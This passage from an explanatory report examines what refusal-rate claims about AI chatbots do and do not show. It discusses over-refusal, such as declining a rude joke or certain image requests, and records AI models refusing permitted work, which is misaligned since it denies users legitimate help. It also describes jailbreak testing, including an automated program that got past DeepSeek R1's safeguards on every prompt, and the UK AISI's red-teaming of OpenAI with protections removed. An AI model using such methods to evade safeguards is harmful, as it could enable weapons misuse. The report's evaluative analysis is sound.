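- Refusal rates for weapons requests at each level of severity, with the number of prompts, the over-refusal rate, and the chance of a failure over a stated number of attempts.
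- The time that skilled testers needed to find a universal jailbreak against the whole system, what access they had, and whether experts found the resulting answers correct and useful.
- The share of traffic that the classifiers actually covered, including contractors, staff and customers with special permissions.
- The number of attempts a suspicious account can make before the company restricts it, and how easily the same person can open another.
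- An account of which attackers could steal the weights.
- Repeat measurements after release.

Some of this evidence already exists. OpenAI let a team from the UK AI Security Institute look for universal jailbreaks against its biosecurity safeguards. The team had access to versions of the model with some protections removed, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. OpenAI also turned off some defences so that the team could test the others separately. Such a test covers refusals, classifiers and enforcement together, and testers with that much access should find weaknesses faster than an outsider.

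Coverage is harder for outsiders to check, because testers normally attack the product the company gives them. A team with every privilege OpenAI granted could have spent months on Anthropic's public chatbot without learning that the classifiers were off on the contractors' platforms.

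## What the public and officials conclude from refusal claims

Most people who hear that a chatbot refuses 99 percent of harmful requests will never learn which requests the developer tested or whether the outer safeguards were on. Critics worry that these people conclude the model is well defended against someone who wants a biological weapon. System cards cannot show whether people believe this.

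### What surveys show, and an experiment that would settle more

There is little direct evidence of what people conclude from refusal claims, and the closest surveys measure something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The study measured what moves people to act, not how they interpret safety scores. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the critics' view that the public takes refusal rates as evidence of protection against catastrophic misuse. Someone who thinks of children on hearing "AI safety" may take a refusal rate as information about children's safety and conclude nothing about pathogens.

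People disagree about what "AI" means. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* compares two polls from 2025. In the Ipsos poll, Americans split almost evenly on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, 42 percent to 41. In the Pew poll, 50 percent said they were concerned and only 10 percent excited. Second Raven reran one of the polls and found that the answers depended on what respondents took "AI" to mean. A poll on trust in "AI safety" would probably have a worse version of this problem, since specialists don't agree on what that phrase means either.

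A randomised experiment could test the critics' claim directly. Take the two invented models from earlier, of which Model B has the slightly higher total but refuses only 30 percent of weapons requests, half as many as Model A. Researchers would assign people at random to four groups:

- one sees no figures
- one sees only the totals, labelled "safety"
- one sees only the totals, labelled "content rules"
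- one sees the totals and the weapons rates

Each participant then estimates how many of 100 weapons requests Model B would refuse, and picks the model they would rather let strangers use. If people who saw the "safety" totals guessed 90 and people who saw nothing guessed 50, the totals would have inflated confidence by 40 points. If both groups guessed 50, the public already discounts such figures, and critics would have to drop the claim that the totals mislead people. The "content rules" group would show whether the relabelling that critics ask for changes people's answers.

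Researchers would need about 390 people in each of four groups, or 1,560 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share who pick Model B. An online panel could supply them in days. Legislators, journalists and corporate buyers, whose conclusions matter more, would be much harder to recruit.

The same method would work for measuring distrust. One group of participants would watch a chatbot decline a mildly rude joke "for safety reasons", another would watch it decline under the company's house rules, and a third would watch it tell the joke. All would then rate how much they believe the company's claim that it blocks help with biological weapons. Without such results, the evidence consists of individual cases, and the best-documented one involves alarm rather than distrust.

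### DeepSeek's 50 failures

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model, which rivalled the best American models at a much lower reported training cost. On 31 January, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test in which an automated jailbreaking program got past R1's safeguards on all 50 prompts, which the researchers had drawn at random from HarmBench. The test cost less than $50.

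If the 50 prompts followed HarmBench's proportions, about seven would have concerned chemical and biological weapons or illegal drugs. Failing on all 50 is strong evidence about the whole set, since a true failure rate below 94 percent would rarely produce that result. The evidence about those seven prompts' category is weaker, because a model that failed on only two-thirds of such requests would still fail on all seven about one time in 17.

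Journalists described the same prompts very differently. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, listed misinformation, recipes for chemical concoctions, cybercrime instructions and harassment. 9to5Mac quoted Wired, which had said the prompts were designed to elicit "toxic content", a phrase that could have made readers picture slurs rather than nerve gas. Gizmodo's headline was *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers*. BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds*, which covered a separate test by the firm Enkrypt AI, concluded that R1 was more likely to produce harmful content "and, therefore, more dangerous".

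The headlines also made R1 look more unusual than it was. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed on 96 percent of Cisco's prompts, just two prompts fewer than R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 86 percent. Among OpenAI's models, only o1-preview did much better, at 26 percent. Failures on the chemical and biological items would justify the most alarm, but a reader who went through the results by subject noticed that R1, Llama and GPT-4o had done equally badly on them. Millions of people were already using GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

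Five days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a separate claim, this one actually about weapons. When Schneider (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, asked what he would like to say to DeepSeek, Amodei replied that Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not give the number of prompts, the scores or the model version.

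Amodei then told Schneider, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might become so later that year or the next. DeepSeek competes with Anthropic, and Amodei spent much of the interview arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His qualification is more credible because leaving it out would have helped his argument.

By early February, Cisco had reported detailed results on a mixture of harms, and Amodei had made a bare statement about the gravest one, biological weapons. A TechCrunch article, reposted as Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’*, covered both and noted that Cisco had not mentioned biological weapons and that Amodei had given no technical details. At least one reader still confused the two. In an online discussion, this reader quoted Cisco's percentages as if they came from Anthropic's bioweapons test,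 then corrected the comment when someone pointed out the mistake. A mixed score invites this error, which made the danger look better measured than it was.

The alarm had some basis, since R1 clearly had weak safeguards and, if Amodei was right, effectively none on biology. But a missing safeguard is dangerous only if the model can provide dangerous information, and Amodei thought R1 could not. That could change quickly. A researcher who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI wrote in Lawfare that nobody could still count on AI systems being too weak to be dangerous, and asked what would happen when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available. DeepSeek has since improved its refusals, but they are still not robust. *Security Stress Test* found that its V4 Pro model blocked every direct request in tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but attackers with little skill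 still got through 98 to 100 percent of the time.

The comments under Cisco's post show readers drawing opposite conclusions from the same number. One pitied people who had switched to R1 and were "probably data-exploited by malicious hackers", though a jailbreak test measures only what a user can get out of the model. Another thought R1 was better because it was less censored, and a third accused Cisco of running "a self-censorship benchmark". A fourth asked for a few harmless examples of the prompts, which would have helped all the others. People who comment on a security company's blog are hardly typical of the public, but these comments are some of the few records of how ordinary readers interpreted a refusal score.

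### A perfect score for Claude

A month later, the same kind of mixture led to praise. *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported on an audit by Holistic AI, a London firm that tests models. Claude blocked all 37 jailbreak attempts and gave no unsafe answer to 200 further prompts. The firm's definition of "unsafe" included pseudoscientific health treatments, subtle bias in hiring recommendations and risky investment tips without a disclaimer.

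These are fair things to test. The article then mentioned disinformation, hacking campaigns and the worry that chatbots could help people create bioweapons. Lazzaro wrote that these risks were why NASA, the US Navy and the Australian government had banned R1. But a model that never gives a reckless stock tip may still explain how to culture a pathogen. Banning government staff from using a chatbot also doesn't stop anyone else from asking it about weapons.

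A perfect score on a small test does not show that a model never fails. If a model resists all 37 jailbreak attempts, the true success rate of such jailbreaks could still be as high as 8 percent. If it gives no unsafe answers to 200 prompts, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Results also vary between tests. R1 failed on all 50 of Cisco's prompts, then gave unsafe answers to 11 percent of Holistic AI's 200, so DeepSeek could truthfully have advertised it as 89 percent safe.

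Lazzaro did warn readers that "security doesn't equal safety", but the warning was about how companies let customers use their models and whether Anthropic was keeping its voluntary commitments. It did not distinguish bad financial advice from bioweapons. In the article, Lazzaro placed a score covering everyday harms next to a fear about mass casualties. It is unknown whether any reader came away feeling safer from bioweapons.

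### How "safety" came to mean censorship in Washington

In 2022, critics of image filters predicted that people who resented the filters would come to despise the phrase "AI safety". By 2025, officials in Washington were treating the phrase with suspicion, though the filters are only one possible cause.

The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, where leading companies voluntarily shared details of their models. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" but gave no example.

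Lutnick's complaint resembles the one about brand safety, but he accused the government, which he said had let people justify censorship as national security. He was criticizing regulation, and his statement did not mention chatbots that refuse requests, so it can't show that refusals caused the distrust.

The order Trump signed in July 2025 against "woke AI" in the federal government is better evidence of a link. It required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its complaints included an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for other races. Critics would call the second a brand-safety refusal.

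The officials had reasons that people outside their party can recognise. An agency that asks a model for a picture of the Founding Fathers or a summary of a report needs an accurate one. A state that funds tests of acceptable speech can end up deciding what speech is acceptable, a worry shared by critics who cited Hollywood's Hays Code. The July order also applied only to government purchases, so companies could still sell other customers whatever they liked.

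### Weapons testing under two new names

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming changed. Carvao (2025) called it a sign of a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a statement welcoming the fact that the institute's core mission would continue under another name.

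The favourable reading was right about weapons. In the same statement that carried Lutnick's words about censorship, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The officials who distrusted the word "safety" dropped it but kept the focus on severe risks, which is in effect the separation that critics of refusal rates ask for.

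Officials continued to use refusals as evidence. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of "overtly malicious requests" under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The requests covered phishing, malware and other restricted uses, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 aren't downloadable, and their developers' filters may have helped block requests.

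Lutnick drew a broad conclusion, saying the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation combined jailbreaks with price, coding ability and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported them together. A government that had complained about censorship in the name of national security was now using a mixed evaluation that included political speech to make a national-security case against a foreign competitor. The 94 percent jailbreak figure is still a serious result.

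Weapons and cyber testing grew in 2026. In May the centre signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and said its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. A June executive order, prompted mainly by concern about cyberattacks, set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days, along with classified benchmarking, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Later that month a House committee advanced a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law, Roll Call's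 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

The government could be hostile to a company's safety rules and still test its models. In late February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was having Anthropic labelled a supply chain risk, and Trump told agencies to stop using its technology. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) described this as punishment for Anthropic's safety standards and noted that Chinese rivals faced no similar limits. Two months later the Commerce Department's centre was still testing Anthropic's models.

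TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with AI companies and adopted "Super Intelligence" as the official term for AI. The centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its first benchmark with the company Scale AI came out on 28 October and covered chemistry, a subject the government had chosen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions that a chemist might ask for good or bad reasons. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use, and were no more likely to refuse as the risk rose and the benefit fell. Officials can learn far more about weapons from a test like this,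 which the centre and Scale keep from the models, than from a published refusal rate.

The public may learn less from the US centre for AI safety, which has stopped publishing its research. The centre has no permanent leader, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some observers fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. None of this suggests that the earlier dispute about censorship caused the changes. But if the government's weapons results stay private, journalists and voters will have to rely more on the companies' own percentages.

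### Comfort, alarm and distrust compared

Distrust is the best-documented reaction, since a cabinet secretary and a president put it in writing. The July order even cites a refusal of the sort critics complain about. It is unproven, though, that the label "safety" caused this distrust. Officials who disliked refusals to produce certain pictures would probably have disliked them under any name, and distrust of Silicon Valley's moderation is older than chatbots. Critics predicted that resentment of petty refusals would discredit work on preventing catastrophe, but this mostly did not happen in the government's testing programme.

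The evidence for false alarm is weaker, but the error is easier to identify. Journalists treated a score covering mixed harms as a measure of danger, and at least one reader mistook it for a bioweapons statistic. The alarm over R1 was partly justified, and it may have done some good if it led DeepSeek to train its later models to refuse direct requests.

The critics' central charge is that refusal claims give false comfort about weapons, but this is also the charge with the weakest support. The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI come closest to a formal accusation, and they concern everyday dangers more than weapons. Sam Altman's broad claim to the Senate about harmful requests could have reassured some people, but the government has since asked for early access to models and classified tests, which it would have little reason to do if refusal rates satisfied officials.

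This comparison is biased, however, because public alarm leads to headlines and officials' anger leads to executive orders, while people reassured by a 99 percent figure leave little record. The small number of documented cases of false comfort is therefore only weak evidence that it is rare.
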